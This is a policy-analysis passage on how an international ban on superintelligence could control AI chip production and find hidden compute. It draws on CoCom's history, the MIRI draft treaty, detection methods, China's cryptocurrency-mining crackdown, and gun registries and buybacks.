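From 1949 to 1994, Western countries restricted technology exports to the communist bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It had 17 members by the end, including Japan and Australia, and its control lists covered chips and chip-making equipment. The Soviet Union and its allies responded by copying Western technology.

Soviet engineers removed the casing from Western chips, photographed them layer by layer and redrew the circuits. American engineers knew about this, and designers at Digital Equipment Corporation etched a message in Russian onto one processor to mock anyone examining it under a microscope.

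| Western product | Introduced | Eastern copy or equivalent | Introduced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 8080 processor | 1974 | K580 (Soviet Union) | About 1977 | 3 years |
| Zilog Z80 processor | 1976 | U880 (East Germany) | 1980 | 4 years |
| Intel 80286 processor | 1982 | U80601 (East Germany) | About 1989 | 7 years |
| 1-megabit memory chip | About 1985 | U61000 (East Germany) | 1988, samples | 3 years |

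The delays understate the gap, because making a sample chip is much easier than making millions at a reasonable cost. A 1989 East German planning report put the cost of a 256-kilobit memory chip at over 500 marks, while the world price was around 5 marks in Western currency.

The Soviet Union repeatedly got around Western trade controls. Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, used front companies to send it more than $10 million worth of American electronics and chip-making equipment in the late 1970s. In 1983, West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an advanced American computer on their way to the Soviet Union. The CIA estimated in 1985 that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years to 4–6 years, largely because the Soviets had acquired Western technology. Nobody knows what share of the illegal trade the authorities caught.

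Copying is harder now, because photographs of an H100 would reveal some of its circuits but not how to print them, and ASML's machines are more complex than anything CoCom controlled. However, CoCom only had to preserve a lead. A country seven years behind in 2026 would have the technology of 2019, when TSMC was already mass-producing 7 nm chips. The lag would also shrink if the ban's members stopped improving their own chips.

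### How MIRI would control production

Article VI of the MIRI draft requires inspectors to track AI chips from fabrication until installation in a declared cluster. The treaty's technical body would coordinate this monitoring, which would cover logic chips, high-bandwidth memory, packaging, testing and assembly. A plant that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips until they can. If an owner closes or converts a plant, inspectors must supervise the process before monitoring ends.

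The rules on sales depend on the product and the buyer:

| Product | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval expected, with tracking | Refusal expected |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Refusal expected |
| Other chips at 28 nm or better, and equipment for them | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation |

The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter than those for chips because a chip lasts a few years, while a factory can make new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The United States and China, the Executive Council's first members, could each veto an equipment sale, even one to another member.

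The council could also cap annual output at a level that allows for replacing old chips and modest growth but prevents stockpiling. If the stock at the end of 2026 were 53 million H100-equivalents and 10% failed each year, the cap would have to allow 5.3 million chips a year for replacements alone. It would limit how quickly a member could expand after leaving, but it could not stop someone from diverting a few hundred chips.

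Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them would be a stronger measure. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Their proposal keeps the factories because people would otherwise lose the benefits of AI services and other permitted uses. If monitoring proved infeasible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning all new AI chips.

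### Is an incomplete coalition enough?

MIRI argues in a separate post that the ban could work without every country joining. A coalition of China, the United States and their close allies would control almost all the chips, factories and cloud services, so a non-member couldn't train a leading model in a reasonable time. The coalition would give its members access to supervised computing power, ban imports of AI services from non-members and restrict their access to materials. If a non-member pursued superintelligence, the coalition would impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks and seize or destroy hardware.

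The argument is convincing for state-of-the-art chips. MIRI considers it virtually impossible for an outside country to make them, and nothing in Russia's or India's record suggests otherwise. The argument is less convincing for older chips, because a larger number of them could still carry out a prohibited run.

MIRI itself raises several objections. Researchers might move to a non-member, and a few could make a large difference there. Members might secretly fund work abroad. Companies outside the ban could undercut those inside it, which would then lobby their governments to stay out or leave. Monitoring non-members would also be expensive, especially while the coalition was small. To address these problems, the draft would make it illegal for members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere.

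Better algorithms could also erode the coalition's advantage in hardware. MIRI thinks a rogue state with few chips would need many years to do this. But if algorithms kept improving by a factor of three a year, the number of H100-equivalents needed for a month-long run would fall from 384 to 14 in three years. MIRI's view depends on the research ban slowing progress everywhere, including in countries that have not signed it.

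The nuclear comparison is not very reassuring either. MIRI cites North Korea as a country that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suffered heavy sanctions, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and also acquired them. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, which was valuable. But by MIRI's reasoning, even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many, so the coalition would need to stop countries much more reliably than the treaty has, or be willing to use force earlier.

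### How long would a hidden plant take?

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A secret plant could be much smaller, but its owners would have to acquire machines quietly and solve manufacturing problems without the suppliers' engineers. These rough estimates compare three ways of making chips in secret:

| Route | Likely time | Main requirement |
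|---|---|---|
| Secret batch in an existing plant | 3–6 months, with a finished design | Cooperation of managers and engineers |
| New 28 nm or 7 nm plant with diverted foreign machines | 4–7 years | At least one immersion machine, spare parts and experienced staff |
| New plant with entirely home-made machines | 15 years or more | A national equipment industry |

The last estimate reflects China's experience. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, whose teams contributed to Aishengna's machine, began work on lithography in 2002, and 24 years later the machine still contains Japanese parts.

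A new plant would be hard to supply without attracting attention. It would need hundreds of specialised machines and a steady flow of very pure gases and chemicals, including advanced photoresist, most of which is made by Japanese companies. Immersion lithography machines weigh tens of tonnes, come from very few companies and need regular maintenance, so a missing machine or an unexplained order for parts would be a useful warning. Several hundred experienced engineers would also have to leave other jobs. Electricity use would be a weaker clue, since a line making 1,000 wafers a month might use only 5 to 10 megawatts, similar to many ordinary factories.

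A secret batch would leave far fewer traces because the plant, its machines and its staff would all have a legitimate purpose. The 14 wafers needed at 7 nm would also be less than 0.1% of the output of a plant that processes 20,000 a month. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors weighed and sometimes X-rayed vehicles leaving former missile plants. Those checks worked because missiles are large, but a standard carrier of 25 wafers fits in the boot of a car. Inspectors at a chip plant would therefore have to count wafers inside the building, from the first process step to the last, including those the plant reports as defective.

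## How could authorities find hardware that does not report itself?

Authorities can find a large data centre from its cooling equipment and electricity use, but a building with a few hundred chips looks like any other business from outside. Based on public evidence, the dividing line between sites that can be found this way and those that can't is around 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, a search depends mainly on sales records, inspections and people who know about the hardware.

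### MIRI's timetable and ratings

In an appendix to the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues set deadlines for registering clusters, starting with the largest. The last column shows how long the smallest cluster in each group would need to complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time to complete a prohibited run |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
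| Above 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Above 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Above 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |
| Single chip | Never | 32 years |

Each registration deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in its group could finish a run begun on day 1 (last column). Larger clusters in the same group could finish much earlier. A cluster of 5,000 chips would need 2.3 days to finish a run but could stay unregistered until day 10. A cluster of 99 chips could complete six prohibited runs before its two-year deadline.

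Governments can meet the first deadlines only if they prepare. Scher and colleagues expect them to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. On day 1, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Owners would have to declare all covered clusters within the first few months, and officials would spend the rest of the two years finding small undeclared clusters.

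Scher and colleagues expect this order to secure most chips quickly, because they assume that a few very large clusters hold most of them. They based the assumed distribution on a public dataset of AI supercomputers. Epoch AI estimates that its data on such clusters covered only 10–20% of their total computing power in early 2025, and coverage of Chinese companies was particularly poor. The estimated number of small clusters is therefore largely an extrapolation.

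The appendix also rates how useful each method would be at each size. In the table below, ● means very useful, ○ means somewhat useful but unreliable, and – means no rating. The first symbol in each cell is for a government searching its own territory, and the second is for checking on another country.

| Method | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory declarations | ● ● | ● ● | ● ● | ● ● |
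| Sales and supply records | ● ● | ● ● | ○ ● | ○ ● |
| Inspections | ● ● | ● ● | ● ● | ○ ○ |
| Satellites and aircraft | ● ● | ○ ○ | – – | – – |
| Electricity monitoring | ○ ● | – – | – – | – – |
| Interviews and human intelligence | ● ○ | ● ○ | ● ○ | ○ ○ |
| Whistleblowers | ○ ● | ○ ● | ○ ● | ○ ● |
| Black-market monitoring | – ● | ○ ● | ● ● | ● ● |
| Sting operations | – – | – – | ● – | ● – |
| Firmware tracking | – – | – – | ○ ○ | ○ ○ |

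These ratings are Scher and colleagues' judgements, not measurements, and have no probabilities or error rates. Some are hard to explain. At the two smallest sizes, sales records get a better rating for foreign inspectors than for domestic authorities, although Scher and colleagues would give domestic authorities the complete records and suggest that foreign inspectors might see only samples. The high rating for declarations assumes honest owners, since a declaration can't reveal a cluster whose owner lies about it. No method has a rating for single chips.

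### What satellites can see

Cooling equipment is the best visual clue, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's researchers use satellite images to identify the type of cooling at a site and count the units and, where possible, the fans on each. From this they estimate the site's power demand. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that they also use land-use maps and permits for gas turbines.

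Authorities can find large computing sites by their unusual cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers is worth investigating.

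A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings also have. Sharper images don't help distinguish these sites from ordinary buildings, because the cooling equipment is the same.

Thermal images have a similar limit. Landsat satellites measure heat in squares about 100 metres wide. At 15°C, the ground in one square emits roughly 3.9 megawatts of infrared radiation. A 10-megawatt data centre releases more than twice as much heat, while 16 H100s release 0.3% as much. Even if all the heat from those chips radiated upward, the square would appear only about 0.2°C warmer, which is less than the usual difference between neighbouring roofs.

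Thermal cameras work better when the police already suspect a particular building. In May 2021, officers in Sandwell, England, flew a drone over an industrial unit that they believed was a cannabis farm. Its thermal camera detected a lot of heat, but the officers had to enter the building to learn that the heat came from about 100 Bitcoin-mining computers.

### How much electricity a cluster uses

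An H100 draws up to 700 watts, a little under 60% of the average American home's 1.2 kilowatts (about 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year). Scher and colleagues liken the chip's consumption to a home's, which is about right if the rest of the server is included. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, based on the specifications for Nvidia's servers.

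The next table excludes the building's cooling. The number of homes is based on the chips alone.

| H100s | Chips alone | With servers | Equivalent in average American homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 kW | 1.3 kW | 0.6 |
| 16 | 11.2 kW | 20 kW | 9 |
| 384 | 0.27 MW | 0.5 MW | 220 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 1.3 MW | 570 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 13 MW | 5,700 |

Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as a powerful home car charger. Home chargers typically use 7 to 11 kilowatts, and a milling machine or welder in a small workshop can draw 10 kilowatts or more. But a car charges for a few hours and a workshop closes at night, while chips in a training run work day and night. Running continuously, the 16 chips would use 98,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That would stand out on a household bill but not on a business's, since the average American commercial customer uses around 75,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

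A thousand H100s draw 0.7 megawatts, roughly as much as several motorway fast chargers running at once, or a large hospital. An electricity company would know about such a customer but would have difficulty telling whether it was training AI, because cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also draw steady power day and night. Even a hidden data centre drawing 10 megawatts would be one of many customers of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts.

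False alarms become overwhelming when authorities search for smaller clusters. Suppose a test of electricity records caught 99% of hidden clusters and wrongly flagged only 1% of other customers. Applied to a million medium-sized businesses, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and a real test would probably do worse.

A substantial training run can need little power. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, was trained in France on 384 A100 GPUs for almost four months in 2022. The run took roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP, two-fifths of the draft's limit for a prohibited run. Ansari reports that it used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is the output of a single motorway fast charger.

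Electricity use becomes a weaker clue as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. A 10-megawatt site that held 10,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 26,000 if its owner could replace the chips with models two years newer. A ban that stopped the sale of better chips would also prevent this.

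### Sales records and black markets

Sales records can lead authorities to clusters too small for satellites to spot. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, then comparing them with owners' declarations. They expect the records to help find hardware that states are hiding too, because even classified programmes probably bought their chips through ordinary suppliers at some point.

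Investigators could also look for purchases other than chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres need many other specialised components, and that documents from the suppliers of these components could reveal an undeclared site. A large order for cooling equipment or high-speed network switches from a company with no known data centre would be worth investigating. An order for two servers, enough for 16 H100s, would not stand out.

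Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They think investigators could trace all but around a million of the 20.2 million chips in that data. That million is a rough ceiling for a single hidden cluster, although the missing chips would more likely have many owners and could fill 62,500 clusters of 16.

Records usually identify the first buyer, who may have since moved or resold the chips. Tracking a shipment can show where it actually goes. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) reports that American authorities used tracking to find out whether AI hardware was ending up in China. Tracking helps with deliveries that officials already consider risky, but it can't locate chips delivered years ago.

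Authorities could monitor the black market for hardware missing from sales records. A report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes one smuggler's order of servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. Sales this large involve banks, freight companies and several middlemen, any of whom might talk or leave records. Smaller purchases would be much easier to overlook. At $50,000 per chip, 384 H100s would cost about $19 million and 16 would cost $800,000.

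CNAS also found many online listings for restricted chips, so police can pose as buyers or sellers. Scher and colleagues consider such sting operations very useful against clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Stings work best on people who are still trading, because an owner who bought enough hardware before the ban and never sells any has no reason to contact an undercover officer. Offers to buy surrendered chips might reach some of these owners.

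### Inspections

Inspectors can easily recognise a data centre once they are inside, because rows of servers and their cooling equipment are distinctive. Choosing the right building to inspect is harder. A pair of servers fits in one cabinet, and many offices, universities and hospitals have rooms full of legitimate servers. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to open cabinets and check chip models, which they can't do in every computer room in a country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that inspectors would struggle with data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden.

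For suspected sites abroad, the MIRI draft allows *challenge inspections*. A member presents its evidence to the Executive Council, and if the council agrees, the host country must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors. Each country would have to accept no more than 20 of these inspections a year, unless the council changed the limit. At that rate, checking the 10,000 false alarms from the hypothetical electricity test would take 500 years, so challenge inspections make sense only after other evidence has narrowed the search.

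A more serious weakness is that the council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The other country might treat a veto as evidence of cheating, but inspectors still could not enter the building. The draft's model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, is stricter, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no member had requested one by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect. Governments seem reluctant to make such a public accusation, and might hesitate under an AI treaty too.

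### People who know about the hardware

A large secret project needs people to buy chips, install cooling, repair servers and write software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews highly feasible sources of information that could be available within a year. Human sources have exposed secret facilities before. In 2002, an Iranian exile group publicly revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had not declared to international inspectors.

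The draft treaty tries to make reporting safer by banning retaliation, cancelling confidentiality agreements that would prevent reporting, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It does not offer them money. Scher and colleagues think that payment would give people a stronger reason to come forward, but that governments may dislike paying citizens to inform on their own country.

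A simple formula shows why the number of people matters. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of exposing a project in a given year, then:

- chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person had a 1% chance of exposing the project in a given year, a project of 1,000 people would almost certainly be exposed within a year. The chance would be 63% for 100 people and 5% for five. But nobody knows the true chance per person. The physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed secrets, including the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme, to derive a deliberately low estimate of about four in a million. At that rate, a project of 1,000 people would have a 0.4% chance of exposure each year. These calculations also assume that each person's chance is independent, which is unrealistic for a secret military programme, where people influence and watch one another.

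Splitting hardware among many small sites would probably require more people, which helps the authorities. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) used a simulator to study a secret project that trains a leading model over the internet. It found that the draft's memory limit would almost double the project's cost and force it to use five times as many sites. The project would then need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI doubts that all of them would stay silent. This staffing problem applies only to leading models, since one or two people could look after a single cluster of 16 chips, which could do plenty of post-training.

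### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has already tried to shut down a large number of privately owned specialised computers, which were used to mine Bitcoin. Miners compete for newly issued coins by running chips that perform trillions of calculations a second. In May 2021, the government announced a crackdown on mining, partly because of financial risk, and provinces with many mines began closing them. In September, the government ordered a nationwide phase-out.

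The table shows China's share of global Bitcoin mining. The figures up to 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The last figure is an estimate by Hashrate Index, a mining data service, which Reuters reported in November 2025.

| Date | China's share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
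| October 2025 | 14% |

The first shutdowns clearly had a large effect. The total rate of Bitcoin mining, which anyone can estimate from the network's public records, roughly halved between mid-May and early July 2021. Many owners sent their machines to other countries, and the American share of mining rose from 17% in April to 35% in August.

But the zero was probably wrong. Cambridge's estimates depend on the internet addresses that miners use, which don't always show where a machine is. Nobody could have built a fifth of the world's mining capacity in a month, so the jump to 22% in September suggests that many mines had kept running or soon restarted.

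Chinese authorities used several methods to find cryptocurrency mines. Inner Mongolia opened a telephone hotline for reports from the public. Sichuan ordered 26 suspected mines to close and told electricity companies to search for others. Jiangsu examined internet traffic and found 4,502 addresses involved in mining, which together used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 2.4 kilowatts per address, enough for one or two machines, so electricity records alone would have been unlikely to reveal them.

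One of the largest known cryptocurrency mines ran for years because a local official protected it. A company in Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, operated more than 160,000 machines and at times used about a tenth of the city's electricity. Xiao Yi, the city's Communist Party secretary, supported the company and helped disguise its business. An anti-corruption investigation exposed his role in 2021, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Electricity records are of little use to a foreign inspector if the officials who supply them are part of the scheme.

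The surviving industry is bigger than its 14% share suggests, because the Bitcoin network performed about seven times as many calculations in October 2025 as in April 2021. If the estimates are right, China was doing about twice as much mining as before the ban. With efficient machines, this would take roughly 3 gigawatts, as much power as 4 million H100s would draw, not counting the rest of their servers. It's hard to believe that so much equipment was hidden from a government that controls the electricity grid. Local officials probably tolerated much of it, since mines buy surplus power and bring in revenue.

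The mining ban is a useful comparison because miners, like AI developers, run racks of specialised chips that use steady power and give off heat. The government had strong powers over companies, electricity and the internet, and had no foreign inspectors to accommodate. Even so, a large mining industry either survived the ban or returned after it.

In other ways, miners were easier to find than AI developers would be. They had to stay connected to earn anything, while a training run can continue offline. They also gathered in regions with cheap electricity, their main running cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about $490 of electricity a year, less than 2% of its typical 2024 price, so a secret AI project could afford to operate almost anywhere. Anyone could also see from the public mining total when machines resumed mining, but no comparable figure exists for AI training.

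An AI ban would be easier to enforce than China's ban on cryptocurrency mining in some ways. Thousands of people had a reason to break the mining rules because even one machine could earn money, whereas far fewer people want to train a forbidden AI model. A government that considered AI a threat to human survival would also try harder than one worried about speculation and wasted electricity. Miners could legally move abroad, but a global ban would leave AI developers with few places to go. But China could tolerate some remaining mining without much harm, while a few hundred chips might be enough to make a superintelligence ban fail.

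### How likely are authorities to find a hidden data centre?

Koopmanschap and Barten report the closest thing to a measured detection rate, from a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence about small data centres, since a program that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The test also covered known facilities, not ones whose owners were trying to hide them.

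Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They note that intelligence agencies may have better detection methods than public researchers know about.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic in Plan A, its July 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox report a similar estimate from the group, that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. Both figures are shares of a total, so they don't give the chance of finding a particular hidden site. If manufacturers have sold 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, the missing 1.5%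 would be about 800,000.

*Additional research for Plan A* calls its modelling of secret projects a best guess and says that many team members had different intuitions. In the online debate about the plan, one participant put the chance that spies would discover a secret project at over 70%. The participant gave no calculation and assumed that the leading powers had already begun dismantling their chip industries.

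The AI Futures Project can accept a large number of missing chips because it thinks a secret project would progress slowly. One version of its scenario gives the secret project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The group calculates that a roughly similar project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. However, the same hardware could complete a prohibited training run in 33 minutes at the chip speed the draft treaty assumes.

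Both positions can be reasonable, because Scher and colleagues set their limit low to allow for uncertainty about where the danger begins. But the two positions require very different searches. If only projects with hundreds of thousands of chips are dangerous, authorities have a good chance of finding them with satellites, electricity data and sales records. If 384 chips are enough to be dangerous, authorities would have to find a half-megawatt site among thousands of ordinary businesses, and they would probably need an informant.

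## Which controls on sale, ownership and manufacture would a ban need?

Since a search would probably miss a hidden set of a few hundred chips, a ban would also have to stop people from assembling one. Governments could limit how many AI chips someone may own, record who buys and resells them, and pay owners to give up chips they already have. They have tried similar controls on guns and drug ingredients, and can learn from the failures.

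### How many chips could someone own?

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the limit at eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Its online supplement explains why in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals*. A limit that is too low would hamper a few people's interesting projects, while one that is too high could kill everyone. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few individuals.

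An earlier version of the MIRI draft, *If Anyone Builds It*'s *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, doubled the book's limit from 8 to 16. A footnote calls 8 clearly safe and 16 probably safe for some time. Scher and colleagues kept 16 because it fits their limits on training runs, spares hobbyists, and avoids the need to find smaller sets of chips, which are harder to detect. A lower limit could still be useful where inspectors can't enforce it, because a whistleblower could report violations.

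The table compares both limits with the draft's threshold of one H100-equivalent, above which governments should monitor sales. The last column shows how many owners, each at the limit, would have to pool their chips to reach the 384 that could complete a prohibited run in a month.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate price | RTX 4090s with the same speed | Time to 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | Owners needed for 384 |
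|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31,000 | 6 | 3.2 years | 384 |
| 8 | $250,000 | 48 | 146 days | 48 |
| 16 | $500,000 | 96 | 73 days | 24 |

Lowering the limit from 16 to 8 would mainly affect small companies and university laboratories with two standard eight-GPU servers. They would have to move the servers to a monitored site or give one up. A secret project that combined lawful sets of chips would need twice as many accomplices.

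The draft's limit applies to each set of chips rather than to each owner. A company with 24 offices could arguably keep 16 H100s in each, provided it never linked them or used them for the same job. The draft forbids owners to split up existing clusters to escape monitoring, but it would be hard to prove why a company had bought its chips in small lots. A limit per owner would close this loophole, though officials would then have to work out who owns each shell company.

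### Registering sales and resales

A register could show who is collecting small sets of chips and where old chips went after their first sale. Under the draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice new clusters. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip but decided against it. They expect few loose chips to remain once inspectors have catalogued the covered clusters, and whistleblowers to help expose new ones. The first expectation is a guess, and if only 0.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2026 were loose, there would be about 265,000 of them.

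Registering new chips would be fairly cheap because so few companies make them. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* describes an earlier proposal for a global registry in which every AI chip has a unique identifier. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, is stricter than the MIRI draft on this point. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the plan would require buyers to register, accept inspections and get government permission to resell.

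Old chips are a harder problem, because their owners would have to report them. New York State required owners of certain semi-automatic rifles to register them by 2014. By mid-2015 they had registered about 44,000, while a gun-industry group estimated that the state had nearly a million. Even if there were only 200,000, about four-fifths were unregistered.

The United States has had much more success with machine guns. Owners have had to register them since 1934, and buyers need federal approval for each transfer. In 1986 Congress closed the registry to new civilian guns, which left about 176,000 that private owners can trade. Prices rose from around a thousand dollars to tens of thousands, and police very rarely link a registered machine gun to a murder. It helped that the government started regulating machine guns when they were rare and later cut off the supply.

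People get around the machine-gun registry by converting ordinary guns. A cheap part can make a pistol fire automatically, and federal agents recovered about 5,500 such parts between 2017 and 2021, nearly seven times as many as in the previous five years. Owners could get around a chip register in a similar way, by cabling several lawful sets of AI chips into one unlawful cluster. Whoever runs the register would therefore have to look for owners who might be working together.

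Buyers can get around limits on individual purchases, as they have with drug controls. Since 2006, American pharmacies have recorded the names of people who buy pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine, and limited how much each person may buy. Police found about 24,000 methamphetamine laboratories and dump sites in 2004, but about 7,000 in 2007, after states and then the federal government tightened their rules. By 2010 the number had risen to around 15,000. Producers had switched to smaller batches and were paying groups of people to each buy the legal amount.

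Collecting AI chips this way would be harder, because each one costs as much as a car. But a project would need only 24 cooperative buyers, each buying 16 chips, to reach 384.

### What gun buybacks achieved

A register has to be paired with a way of removing chips already in private hands. After mass shootings, Australia and New Zealand banned many semi-automatic guns and paid owners to surrender them.

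| | Australia, 1996–97 | New Zealand, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns surrendered | About 640,000 | About 60,000 |
| Share of all guns in the country | Roughly a fifth | Roughly 4–5% |
| Estimated number of banned guns beforehand | No reliable count | 56,000–173,000 |
| Compensation | About A$320 million | About NZ$102 million |

Neither the Australian nor the New Zealand government could say what share of the banned guns it had collected. Several Australian states had never registered rifles and shotguns. New Zealand had stopped registering most of them in 1983, so police had records of only about 15,000 military-style weapons. New Zealanders are estimated to have surrendered between about a third and nearly all of the banned guns.

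Many guns in Australia remained outside the authorities' control. In 2016 the country's criminal intelligence agency estimated that at least 260,000 guns were held illegally. A three-month amnesty without compensation in 2017, twenty years after the buyback, brought in another 57,000 guns of all kinds. Australians also replaced the guns they had given up with types that were still legal, and by the mid-2010s they owned about as many guns as before the ban.

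A gun buyback that misses some guns can still save lives, because nobody can use the guns it removes, but a chip buyback that misses some chips may leave enough for a prohibited training run. If people had hidden 5,000 H100-equivalents and surrendered 80%, the remaining 1,000 could complete such a run in 12 days if somebody brought them together. Buybacks also appeal most to people who intend to obey the law, so the remaining chips would probably belong to the owners a government has most reason to worry about.

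### What a chip buyback would cost

Nobody knows how many data-centre chips are in sets of 16 or fewer, so any cost estimate needs an assumption. If the smaller, unidentified owners kept their one-eighth share of the world's stock, they would hold about 6.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The table shows the cost if 1% to 20% of those are in small sets and governments pay $30,000 per H100-equivalent.

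The table's figures for gaming cards are based on the assumptions that 2% to 10% of the 175 million desktop cards sold since 2022 are high-end models and that these cost $1,500 on average.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips in small sets (H100-equivalents) | 66,000 | 330,000 | 1.3 million |
| Cost of buying them | $2 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| High-end gaming cards | 3.5 million | 8.8 million | 17.5 million |
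| Cost of buying them | $5 billion | $13 billion | $26 billion |

A coalition of rich countries could afford even the high estimates, but the cost would rise with delay. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* reports that total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the price of computing falls 30% a year. If small sets grew as fast as the total, each year of delay would multiply the cost by about 2.3 (3.3 × 0.7).

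The price would also be hard to set. Smugglers have charged around $50,000 per H100, so an official offer of $30,000 would not tempt an owner who is willing to sell illegally. A higher offer announced in advance would encourage people to buy chips to resell to the government. Officials could pay only for chips bought before the announcement, but that would again require sales records. Compulsory purchase would not save much money in the United States, because the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property.

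Storage in a monitored facility would be much cheaper, because owners would keep their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest subsidising electricity to encourage owners to take part. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, free electricity for 330,000 H100s would cost around $300 million a year, plus cooling and space. Scher and colleagues expect storage and compensation to be very useful for finding domestic sets of 16 to 100 chips, but only somewhat useful for checking on another country. A state with a secret project would not accept the offer.

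A general buyback of gaming cards would be poor value. Almost all owners have a single card, which is far below any proposed limit, and they would probably spend the money on a new one, as many Australians did with guns. New Zealand's gun buyback cost as much as NZ$35 million to administer, or roughly US$370 per gun. At that rate, processing 8.8 million cards would add more than US$3 billion. Governments could get more for their money by offering to buy cards from companies that hold many, such as rental services and former cryptocurrency miners.

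### Broken chips, repair and scrap

The MIRI draft would have inspectors certify the destruction of every broken chip and would ban salvaging or reselling parts without permission. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

Certifying failed chips would be a large job. If 10% of 53 million H100-equivalents failed each year, inspectors would have to certify about 14,500 a day, and 384 would fail roughly every 40 minutes. Inspectors could handle this volume by collecting broken chips at a few sites and crushing them in batches, provided that someone checks each serial number first, because a photograph of a pile of circuit boards would be easy to fake.

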